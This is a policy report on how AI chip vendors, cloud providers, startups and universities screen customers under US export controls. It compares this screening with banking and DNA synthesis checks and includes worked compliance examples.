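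Some companies, worried about their reputation and about badly designed laws, had already begun to screen orders. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that a 2004 US law on smallpox carried a minimum of 25 years in prison and was worded so loosely that manufacturers feared an ordinary order might break it. Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for better rules, but it relied on volunteers and faded away.

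The next attempt nearly produced a weaker standard. In 2009 a group of German companies was finishing a code under which experts would review suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a faster and cheaper automatic check with no human review. Critics said it was worse than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it by September. In November GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol included human review.

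#### How IGSC members screen

IGSC members check both the order and the customer:

1. Software compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with at least one general DNA database. It also checks which proteins the DNA would produce.
2. If there is a worrying match, an expert accepts the order, asks for more checks on the customer, or rejects it.
3. The company collects every customer's name, institution and address, and checks the name against national lists of barred buyers.
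4. Anyone ordering DNA from a regulated pathogen must explain its use, and the company verifies the customer independently. Since 2017, members have promised to supply such DNA only to genuine laboratories.

Members keep their screening records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 version of the protocol, they don't sell DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller unless they can identify the end users.

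#### How much of the market they cover

The consortium's five founders together had 80% of the synthetic DNA market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). IFP, a US think tank, later gave the same figure for the consortium's share of the industry in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that members have most of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

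IGSC members make up a much smaller share of companies than of sales. The IGSC had 23 members in 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), and IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) puts the number of gene synthesis providers worldwide at roughly 200. The number of companies matters more here than their sales because someone trying to avoid the checks needs only one careless provider, however small.

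Screening can help even if some providers don't do it. IFP modelled an attacker who doesn't know which providers screen and risks an investigation with each order. In the model, raising the share of providers that screen from 10% to 20% made little difference, but the benefit grew quickly above 50% to 60%. IFP therefore wants more than 80% of providers to screen. It opposes public lists of those that do, because they also reveal which ones don't.

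#### What tests have found

In a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised DNA from which a skilled laboratory could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies were IGSC members, so some members accepted the orders too. The IGSC objected that the companies knew the orders were linked to well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened correctly. The objection is reasonable with regard to customer checks, so the test is weak evidence of how members would treat an unknown customer.

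IFP itself had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome sent to a coworking office, and the supplier asked no questions. IFP does not name the supplier or say whether it was a member.

In 2025, researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations tested the screening software. They found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some tools missed them. After a software update, the tools flagged 97% of the dangerous orders. The IGSC tests a company's screening when the company joins but, as of 2022, did not require later tests, so a member's screening could become outdated without anyone noticing.

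Voluntary screening stalled mainly because of cost. IFP says the software is cheap or free, but checking a customer by hand costs about $14. In one study, using AI for much of the work reduced that to $1.18. A provider that skips the check saves this money and loses almost no private benefit.

#### Where the mandates stand

The US government issued voluntary guidance for gene synthesis companies in 2010. Some commenters on the draft wanted a list of approved customers, but officials thought it impractical because companies would have to share their customer lists and update them constantly. Officials also declined to give refused customers a right of appeal. A shared list of approved customers and a right of appeal would both be useful to buyers that Nvidia leaves off its own list.

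A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute said the government could get gene synthesis companies to screen by telling the researchers it funds to buy from companies that do. The Biden administration adopted such a rule in 2024, to apply from 26 April 2025, but the Trump administration ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027.

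Under the new policy, federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with approved software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test both suppliers and software. Researchers who buy elsewhere can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to do the work.

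The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, but it still affects a large share of the market. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. US buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). If funded customers spend as much as others, the policy directly affects 22% to 30% of world purchases. It can also change how foreign companies screen their other customers. IFP spoke to a German provider that adopted better screening software so that its customers could qualify for US grants.

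Congress could require screening in the rest of the US market. The U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write rules for all sellers. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), researchers, technology executives and former officials support mandatory screening. NTI still listed the bill and a similar one in the House as pending on 12 November.

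The UK has had voluntary guidance since October 2024, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. In August 2026 the government was considering a law that would require providers to verify customers and report suspicious activity, according to Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026). The European Commission has proposed an EU-wide mandate because national rules differ or don't exist. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

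After the poliovirus experiment, it took about seven years for voluntary action to produce a working screening protocol that most of the market used. Voluntary screening did not reach most of the smaller providers over the next 17 years. The US mandate adds outside testing and a penalty, and gives even reluctant companies a commercial reason to screen.

| Step | Banking | Gene synthesis | AI chips |
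|---|---|---|---|
| First lasting industry agreement | 1977, in Switzerland | 2009 | None |
| First international standard | 1990 | 2024 | None |
| Binding US customer checks | 2003 | 2027, for federally funded purchases | 2023, for the buyer's ultimate parent |

### How AI chips compare

AI chip vendors should find it easier to agree on customer checks than banks did, because there are far fewer vendors. The United States alone has more than 4,000 insured banks, while Nvidia and AMD make most AI chip sales outside China. By Voronoi's figures, Nvidia accounted for about 93% of the computing power the two companies shipped in late 2025, well above IFP's 80% target for DNA.

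But IFP's target is measured in companies and depends on attackers being unable to tell which ones screen. Chip buyers know that Nvidia does. A smuggler can also approach any of the many server makers and distributors that resell Nvidia's chips, which makes the chip trade more like banking than it first appears.

#### What a seller can trace

A gene synthesis company can learn something about an order's purpose from the DNA sequence, because a smallpox sequence looks different from the gene for a harmless protein. A chip seller has to rely almost entirely on what it can learn about the buyer, since a hospital and a weapons laboratory might want the same Nvidia server. Gene synthesis shows that companies can run customer checks cheaply, but those checks would catch less in the chip trade than they do in gene synthesis.

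Chips are easier to track after a sale than DNA or money. They have serial numbers, use a lot of electricity and cannot be copied at home, whereas a laboratory can copy DNA in an afternoon. Each bank that money passes through keeps a record, but the money mixes with other money and crosses borders in seconds.

A missed order also matters less with chips, because 50 smuggled chips are too few to train a leading AI model, whereas one missed DNA order might be enough for a catastrophe. Checks that catch only some smugglers can still slow down a Chinese developer that needs thousands of chips, as long as they catch the large orders.

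#### Resale and customers' customers

Banks deal with resale through correspondent banking, in which a large bank handles payments for a smaller one. The large bank checks the smaller bank and asks about its controls, but the FATF said in 2016 that it does not generally have to check each of the smaller bank's customers. Nvidia's reported demand for neoclouds' customer lists goes further. It is closer to the IGSC's rule on resellers, but that rule covers only DNA from regulated pathogens, a small part of the trade.

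The banking approach would let a neocloud keep its tenants' names private if it could show that its own checks worked. In banking, this depends on supervisors who inspect the smaller bank. No authority in Malaysia or Japan inspects how neoclouds screen their tenants for compliance with US chip rules, so a vendor that relied on a neocloud's own account of its checks would have much less assurance that they worked.

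#### Agreement between governments

China has belonged to the FATF since 2007, and large Chinese DNA companies such as BGI belong to the IGSC. Their participation makes evasion harder, since a buyer refused elsewhere can't count on being accepted in China. The chip controls, however, are meant to keep China from getting computing power, so its government has no reason to help enforce them. Many of the countries where the chips end up also have no equivalent law.

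The US government is trying to put pressure on other countries on its own. Its licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries resembles grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), in that a country's weak controls make buying harder for everyone there. But the FATF publishes its evaluation and tells the country what to fix, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security has not done either for the five countries.

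#### A crime or a country

The biggest weakness in comparing AI chip screening with checks in banking and gene synthesis is that local courts, police and competitors have little reason to support refusing an AI customer. Nearly every country punishes money laundering and bans biological weapons, so a bank in Singapore that reports a drug trafficker is helping its own police. But a Singapore data centre that turns away a Beijing software company may be refusing a customer that has done nothing wrong under Singapore law.

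US sanctions have given banks experience with rules aimed at countries. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, although much of that business was legal in Europe. US authorities could punish the bank because the payments were in dollars and passed through New York. Foreign banks now commonly check customers against US sanctions lists, even where their own governments disagree with the policy. An EU law forbids companies to comply with some US sanctions on Iran, but most large European banks stayed out of Iran anyway.

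Sanctions are therefore a better precedent for chips than money laundering rules. They suggest that foreign companies will screen customers for a purpose they don't share if refusing would cut them off from something they can't replace. For banks that is the dollar, and for neoclouds it is the next generation of American chips. The dollar has been irreplaceable for decades, but a rival chip could become good enough to replace American ones within a few years.

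## What screening requires of cloud providers

A cloud provider has to answer its chip supplier's questions about who owns it and whom it serves, and put many of the same questions to its own tenants. If it doesn't know who owns its tenants, it can't give Nvidia a reliable customer list or tell whether it needs a US licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer checks and contracts promptly.

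### One operator's compliance file

Suppose a company in the Malaysian state of Johor runs 2,000 H100s and wants to buy eight of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell Ultra racks (576 chips) for about $24 million. Malaysian founders and a local pension fund own the company. The table lists what the company's file should contain. Some of the legal duties formally fall on the seller, but the seller can't meet them without the operator's help.

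| Item | What the operator puts in it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership chart | Every owner up to the ultimate parent, with company-register extracts | Law |
| End-use statement | Where the chips will run and for what, signed by a director | Good practice under BIS's 2025 guidance |
| Tenant list for the vendor | Each tenant's name and the capacity it needs | Vendor policy, reported only for Nvidia |
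| Tenants' ultimate parents | The country of each parent's headquarters, and any Chinese owners | Law |
| Computing power per tenant | Number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each | Law in effect, since the licence test depends on the total |
| Contract clauses | Limits on subletting, rights to audit and suspend | Good practice |
| Monitoring | Changes in tenants' ownership and use | Good practice, but a change of use can require a licence |
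| Licence application | The facts above, sent to BIS | Law |
| Records | Copies of everything | Law, generally for five years |

The ownership chart should be easy for this company. The founders and the fund are Malaysian, so the requirement based on a Chinese parent doesn't apply. The end-use statement takes more care. BIS only recommends that sellers ask for one, but a false statement violates the EAR's ban on misrepresentation.

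#### Counting the tenants

The tenant list is the longest part of the file. The operator has rented out all of its H100s, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800.

| Tenant | Headquarters of ultimate parent | H100s | TPP, in millions | Counts as Chinese? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bank | Malaysia | 400 | 6.3 | No |
| Australian mining company | Australia | 550 | 8.7 | No |
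| Singapore game studio | Shenzhen | 350 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Japanese reseller, for customers in Japan | Japan | 250 | 4.0 | No |
| Japanese reseller, for a Beijing developer | Beijing | 250 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Singapore startup, 30% owned by a Chinese fund | Singapore | 200 | 3.2 | Probably not |

Chinese companies rent 600 of the operator's chips, or about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the 12 million that would require a remote-access licence. Those chips are 30% of its capacity, so the operator also passes Nvidia's 51% rule if Nvidia measures the share by number of chips. A distributor that refuses any neocloud with Chinese tenants would still turn the operator away.

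The margin is small. If the Chinese fund controls the startup through its voting rights, the operator may also have to count the startup's 200 chips, which would bring the total to about 12.6 million. The operator would also have missed the Beijing developer if it had checked only the reseller's Japanese address.

The new racks leave even less room under the threshold, because each Blackwell Ultra has a TPP of about 60,000. If the game studio asks for 100 of them, Chinese use rises to a TPP of about 15.5 million, which is over the threshold. The operator could offer the studio about 40 and stay under it.

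If a data centre goes over the limit on computing power provided to Chinese companies, BIS requires the licence for all chips destined for it, not just the chips those companies will use. The operator would therefore need a remote-access licence for all eight racks, even if it had promised seven of them to the bank. This gives the operator a strong reason to keep Chinese tenants at a separate site, provided that the site isn't linked to the others.

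Chip use is harder to count when tenants rent by the hour. A Chinese company might use 100 chips at noon and 800 at midnight. TPP measures a chip's peak performance, so the cautious approach is to count the most chips that Chinese tenants can use at once and enforce that limit in the booking software.

#### Contracts and monitoring

A good tenant contract requires the tenant to name its ultimate parent, report any change within days, and get permission before it sublets. It also lets the operator suspend service without paying damages if BIS requires a licence and the operator doesn't have one. Without the suspension clause, a tenant could argue in a Malaysian court that a US rule doesn't excuse the operator from a contract under local law.

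The operator can do most of its monitoring without looking at tenants' data. Its billing system already shows how many chips each tenant has. The operator can also check company registers every few months and look into payments from unfamiliar companies. A login from China is a reason to ask the tenant about it, but proves little. An engineer from the Malaysian bank may be travelling, while the Shenzhen-owned studio counts as Chinese even if every login comes from Singapore.

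#### The licence and the records

The server maker or distributor would normally apply for the country licence, using the operator's file. If a new tenant later pushes the site over the remote-access threshold, the operator itself has to apply.

Operators that were already over the threshold in November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, which may not be enough time. Under a 1995 executive order, US agencies should resolve a licence application or escalate it within 90 days, but that period can be paused while they wait for information. An operator that applied on the day the rule took effect might still be waiting when its own 90 days ran out.

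Companies must generally keep records of transactions under the EAR for five years. An operator should keep evidence of how it reached each decision as well as the result, because it may need to show that a tenant lied to it convincingly.

### Keeping tenants' names confidential

Nvidia finances some neoclouds, so a competing provider takes a commercial risk when it gives Nvidia its customer list. Many hosting contracts also forbid the provider from naming its customers, so it may need each customer's consent before it can answer Nvidia.

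Nvidia could check much of what matters without knowing tenants' names if the operator gave each tenant a code and listed the country of its ultimate parent and its number of chips. But Nvidia would have to trust the operator's classification, and in a small market an entry such as "Australian parent, 550 chips" might still identify the tenant.

An outside auditor could solve the first problem by checking the names against company registers and the Entity List, then telling Nvidia only whether the operator's totals were right. Merging companies use a similar arrangement, called a clean team, when they need to compare sensitive data before the deal closes. An operator that has to hand over the names itself should at least ask Nvidia to agree in writing that only Nvidia's compliance staff will see them, not its sales or investment teams. Small operators have little power to insist on this while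 they depend on Nvidia for chips.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the names of individual shareholders and directors on the list, but generally not company names, because it protects people. A European provider can't cite US export law as the "legal obligation" that justifies sharing those individuals' names, because the GDPR accepts only obligations under EU or member-state law. The provider would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests and share as little personal data as possible.

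### Earlier proposals for checks by cloud providers

Researchers and US officials had proposed customer checks for cloud providers well before Nvidia asked for lists. Under those proposals, the sensitive information would go to a government.

In October 2023 the AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the US government require cloud providers to identify customers that rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, keep records, and report high-risk cases. The threshold would change as technology advanced, so that the rules didn't apply to ordinary customers. They argued that controlling rentals was more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time, whereas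 a chip is hard to recall once it has been sold.

The November 2026 rule also uses a threshold, but BIS counts only companies from D:5 countries and Macau, while Egan and Heim were concerned with any developer of a sufficiently powerful model. BIS's threshold is also fixed and much lower. A US executive order issued in the same month as Egan and Heim's paper asked developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. About 760 H100s, enough to reach BIS's threshold, would need roughly ten years to do that much 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed.

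In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule of its own for US providers of infrastructure as a service, meaning rented servers, storage and networks. It had two main parts:

- Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, including anyone who owned 25% or more of a customer, and make their foreign resellers do the same.
- They would have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks.

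BIS took comments on its proposed rule until the end of April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final version. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that the reporting duty was based on in January 2025. The identity checks are based on a different order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term, so the government could still revive them.

The proposal covered data centres in the United States, which the November rule leaves out. It would have had little effect on the Johor operator, which is neither a US provider nor a reseller of a US provider's services.

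### How the burden differs between providers

A US hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, has the easiest route to chips in Malaysia. It is exempt from the country licence and already has lawyers and a global compliance system. Counting Chinese tenants across linked sites in several countries is harder. A single deal like Tencent's with Oracle would far exceed the threshold if the chips were abroad.

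An Asian neocloud with Chinese tenants is in the hardest position. In the five listed countries it needs a licence for every purchase, and it may need another because of its tenants. Even with the licences, its distributor may refuse to sell to it. Removing the Chinese tenants would solve most of these problems, but its bank may have lent it the money to build because of those tenants.

A European provider generally needs no country licence and may have few Chinese customers, but the remote-access limit still applies to it, so it must ask every sizeable tenant about its parent company. Most of its screening work is proving that it already complies with the limit.

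Gulf providers were already used to conditions before November 2025, when the US government approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. A provider with 35,000 Blackwell Ultras would reach the remote-access threshold by renting about 200 of them, or 0.6%, to Chinese companies, so it would need to check more than just its largest tenants.

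### What has happened to the rental market

*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), by the economist Garcia Herrero, reports that Chinese firms dominate the market for rented computing power in Southeast Asia. This helps explain why a Singapore company found so few customers without links to China. Garcia Herrero adds that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. That is true of sites built for Chinese tenants, but a large site with only a few Chinese tenants can stay well below it.

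The 7% fall in B300 rental prices is measured from $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to a Liquid Compute index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). At the lower price, an owner renting out 1,000 B300s around the clock would earn about $4.6 million less a year. The fall doesn't clearly show the US rule's effect, because the measurement starts before either the 51% rule or the BIS rule became public, and new supply can also push prices down. But the B300 resales that followed the rule also suggest weaker Chinese demand.

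Lenders reacted even earlier, in response to the smuggling investigation and to controls they expected. On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cited banking executives who said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped. The data-centre stock MN Holdings then fell by as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November, according to *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

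Forecasts of what operators will cancel are much less certain. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, quotes one unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project, who estimated that up to half of signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He also said that operators sign for large amounts of electricity ahead of demand to lock in the price, and reserve half of it for Chinese clients. Some of the cancelled capacity may therefore never have had a tenant. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out.

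Official figures suggest that the boom had begun to slow before the rule. Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud services in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026), and Mustaffa gives 123.5 billion for the first nine months. That leaves under 28 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of almost 48 billion per quarter in the first half. Approvals are large and irregular, so one weak quarter could be chance.

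#### The search for American tenants

Operators are now looking for customers in the United States. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, quotes Liquid Compute's chief executive as saying that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". American customers do not add to the Chinese total, and distance matters little for training a model because nobody is waiting for an answer during a run, which can last for weeks.

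Selling the chips to a US-headquartered company is also attractive, because such a buyer is exempt from the country licence. If an operator in Malaysia resells B300s to a local neocloud instead, it needs a licence and has to screen the buyer as any other seller would.

An American tenant probably doesn't qualify a cloud provider for the same exemption. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". Under the EAR, an end user is the person who receives and uses the goods, and a tenant that logs in from Texas uses the chips without receiving them. A Malaysian neocloud serving mainly American customers would most likely still need a licence for its next rack.

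The US government may also limit this demand. In November President Trump announced a plan to restrict US companies from building data centres abroad, although the details are not final. The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates that the plan could affect about 10% of Malaysia's upcoming capacity, Xinhua reports. If the restrictions also covered renting, operators would lose the customers they are now pursuing.

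### What host governments do

A provider has to follow both US rules and the law of the country it operates in. Host governments have mostly supported the American controls without writing equivalents. They want investment from both the United States and China. Wen (2026) notes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that American and Chinese technology companies have both pledged billions of dollars to South-east Asia. But BIS has threatened to give countries that tolerate evasion a lower status in the US export control system, and to put the companies involved on the Entity List.

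#### Malaysia

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The permit helps to stop physical smuggling but doesn't cover rentals, because a rented chip in Johor doesn't leave the country.

After BIS issued its November rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with it and that the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects. He also wanted the United States to clarify how the rule treated services to third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips unlawfully and that "we cannot simply accuse", but his ministry was investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

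The government went further on 24 November, after BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the country's investment authority would advise operators not to host those companies, lease them space or provide them services. This non-binding advice is broader than the Entity List, which mainly restricts supplying the companies with goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction. The Johor operator should add the seven names to its tenant checks and look for companies acting for others. Tan cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba.

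#### Singapore

Singapore has said that it isn't legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it can still punish people who lie to get round them. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about where servers would end up. A buyer who lies in an end-use statement to Dell or Supermicro therefore risks prosecution in Singapore, which makes these statements a more useful check than if only a US agency could act on them.

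On the day BIS issued the rule, Singapore's government repeated that it did not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It was also assessing how the rule would affect data centres (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). In neither statement did the government tell Singapore operators to refuse lawful Chinese tenants.

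#### Japan and the European Union

Japan controls exports of advanced chips but has announced no limit like the US one on renting them out. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using a large share of about 15,000 Blackwell chips at a site near Osaka run by the Japanese company Datasection. Even a tenth of those chips would be well over the US threshold. A Japanese operator with such a tenant may comply with Japanese law and still need a US licence.

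The EU's export rules also deal mainly with goods, software and technology that leave its territory. In January 2025 the European Commission objected to the AI Diffusion Rule because it would have limited chip purchases by some member states. The November rule removed the reason for that objection, leaving European providers with the remote-access limit. The EU law that forbids compliance with certain foreign sanctions applies only to the measures it lists, such as US sanctions on Iran and Cuba. It does not list the chip rules, so a European provider can refuse a Chinese tenant over the threshold without breaking it.

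### China's countermeasures

According to Stan, China has threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule. China also has laws it could use against a cloud provider. When asked about Nvidia's 51% rule, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of it, but called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment".

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. A Chinese company that loses access to its rented servers could sue the provider in a Chinese court for damages and for an order to end the refusal. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped to enforce the US guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking this law. It could give the same warning to cloud providers that refuse Chinese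 tenants.

The commerce ministry can also put a foreign company on its unreliable entity list if the company breaks off normal business with Chinese firms or discriminates against them. It can then bar the company from trading with or investing in China and refuse entry to its staff. In February 2025 it listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, which it had investigated over an alleged boycott of cotton from Xinjiang. The case is a fairly close precedent because the ministry punished a company for refusing Chinese supplies under pressure from US law.

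How much this matters depends on the provider's ties to China. A judgment from a Shenzhen court would be hard to collect from a Malaysian company with no assets there. But the company might buy its transformers, batteries or cooling equipment from Chinese factories, in which case an export ban would delay its next building. A large cloud group with offices and customers in China has far more to lose.

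A provider can lower the legal risk by refusing no more than it has to. If it offers Chinese tenants capacity up to the threshold, applies for a licence to offer more and records the reason for each refusal, it can argue that it treated them as customers and followed a specific legal limit. That argument is harder to make if its distributor has made it promise to take no Chinese tenants. Sellers that insist on this promise expose the provider to a legal risk that the US rule itself doesn't create.

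However, Beijing may not want to punish many neoclouds. As Stan notes, it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in 2025 to support its own chipmakers, which stand to gain when Chinese developers can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad.

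## What screening requires of startups, universities and researchers

For startups and research groups, screening is usually a form from a cloud provider or distributor. A company that rents eight chips has to say who it is, who owns it, what it will run, and whether anyone else will get access. A university that buys a server also has to say where the server will be installed. An honest buyer with a simple structure may need only a day or two to answer.

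US law places most of the duty on the seller or provider. But providers have to ask every tenant about its parent company, even tenants far from the legal threshold. The buyer's main duty is to answer truthfully.

### Recorded and expected effects

Screening can also lead to delays, refusals, higher prices or a lower place in the queue. The press has reported some delays, when Nvidia paused deliveries to South-east Asia, and some refusals, when it cut its list of Asian buyers. But the reports don't give the number of startups among the companies Nvidia dropped, or mention any universities.

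Higher prices are so far only a forecast. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) cites an unnamed industry source who expects Thai data centres to face slower purchasing and to spend more on verification systems and specialist staff. Small tenants would bear part of that cost if operators passed it on. The fall in B300 rents may even have left startups renting chips in Singapore better off in the short run.

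Nvidia reportedly demands customer lists from neoclouds. The possibility that a neocloud might lose priority because of its customers is an inference from those reports. One whose customers are all small and new may look riskier than one with a single large tenant, but nobody has published a case of this.

### Four buyers

The table applies the legal tests to four hypothetical cases, all involving Nvidia H100s.

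| Buyer or user | Headquarters and ultimate parent | Destination | Use by Chinese companies | Licence needed? | Does nationality matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with a Chinese founder, buying 16 chips | Singapore, with a US parent | Singapore | None | No, if the parent is really run from the US and the seller reports the sale | No |
| University buying 64 chips | Brazil | Brazil | None | Yes | No |
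| Laboratory with 200 chips and a partner in Shanghai | Germany | Germany | 50 chips | No | No |
| Chinese doctoral student using 8 chips | Britain (the university's) | Britain | None | No | Not for using the chips |

#### The Singapore startup

A sale to Singapore normally needs a licence, but the exemption for buyers with a US parent applies here. The founder's Chinese passport doesn't change that, because the licence tests concern where companies are headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its due-diligence duty as covering ownership or control by persons "in" the D:5 countries or Macau. On an ordinary reading, that includes a founder of any nationality who controls the company from Shenzhen, but not a Chinese citizen living in Singapore.

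Startups often set up a Delaware holding company as the parent to suit US investors while everyone works elsewhere, but registration there doesn't make Delaware the headquarters. If the founder runs the group from Singapore, the exemption probably fails and the seller needs a licence for all 16 chips. If the founder runs it from Shenzhen, the group may count as Chinese, and the seller would need a licence even for a delivery to Japan. The startup should keep evidence of where its directors meet and its senior staff work, as well as its Delaware certificate.

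The founder's name will probably come up anyway. Scott Wise, a partner at the US law firm Crowell, advises sellers to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners, the people at the end of each ownership chain. A nervous salesperson could then drop the startup, although the founder's nationality alone is no legal ground for doing so.

#### The Brazilian university

The university has no foreign parent and no Chinese users, but its supplier still needs a licence because Brazil is one of the five listed countries. The same order from a university in Lisbon would not need one. The remote-access limit doesn't apply because the 64 chips total about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of the threshold.

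The EAR's exception for shipments of limited value, known as LVS, doesn't cover AI chips. The control-list entries for these chips rule it out, and its ceilings are at most a few thousand dollars, less than the price of one H100. For buyers with a Chinese parent, and for most of the countries that have needed licences since 2023, *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), lists the few exceptions that sellers may use for AI chips. As of July 2026, the list included replacement parts and certain government uses, but not LVS.

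BIS charges no fee for a licence application, so the main burdens are staff time and waiting. Applications took 38 days on average in fiscal 2023, but thousands had stalled by August 2025, according to Reuters. The 64 chips would cost about $2.4 million at $300,000 for an eight-chip server. Renting as many chips during a 90-day wait, at an assumed $3 an hour each, would cost the university about $415,000, or a sixth of the purchase price.

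#### The European laboratory

The German laboratory lets a university in Shanghai use 50 of its chips for a joint climate model. The laboratory has no Chinese parent and Germany is not on the list of five, so it can buy chips without a licence. The university's share is about 0.8 million TPP, far below the limit. It is unclear whether a university counts as a company for that limit, but the laboratory would be wise to treat it as one.

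The Shanghai university can use hundreds of the laboratory's chips without a licence, but if it bought a single H100 and installed it in the German machine room, the seller would need a licence. BIS applies that requirement to buyers headquartered in China wherever they take delivery. A partnership agreement that gives the university a share in the hardware could therefore create a problem that an agreement to share computing time would not.

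The laboratory also has to check whether any university it works with is on the Entity List. BIS has listed several Chinese universities with military ties, including Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. A listed partner is a red flag for the chip seller, and the laboratory may need a licence to send that partner American software or equipment.

Chinese citizens on the laboratory's own staff don't add to the Chinese total, as long as they are working for the laboratory.

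#### The doctoral student

The eight chips the student uses don't count as computing power for a Chinese company, because the British university owns the cluster and the student is not a company. Even if they did, about 95 such students would have to use the cluster at once to reach the threshold. The chips would count if the student ran jobs for an employer in Beijing, because indirect access counts too.

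Universities sometimes worry about a different part of the EAR, which covers releasing technology to foreign nationals. Giving a foreign citizen controlled technical information or source code can count as an export to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the building. This is called a deemed export, or a deemed re-export if it happens outside the United States. The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines which country counts.

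However, BIS doesn't apply the deemed export rule to AI chips. eCFR's *Regional stability*, which gives the rules as they stood in June 2026, exempts deemed exports and re-exports from the licence requirements for advanced computing. The November rule probably didn't change this, since it deals with shipments, data centres and foundries. But the same section still restricts Chinese citizens' access to some quantum technology and to methods of making the newest kind of transistor, so a student in a chip fabrication laboratory may face a nationality check that a student training models on the cluster does not.

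Logging in to a chip doesn't release the technology behind it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has long held that no export occurs when foreigners run software on a US server, provided that they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A university therefore has more reason to check which software a foreign student can copy than which chips the student can use.

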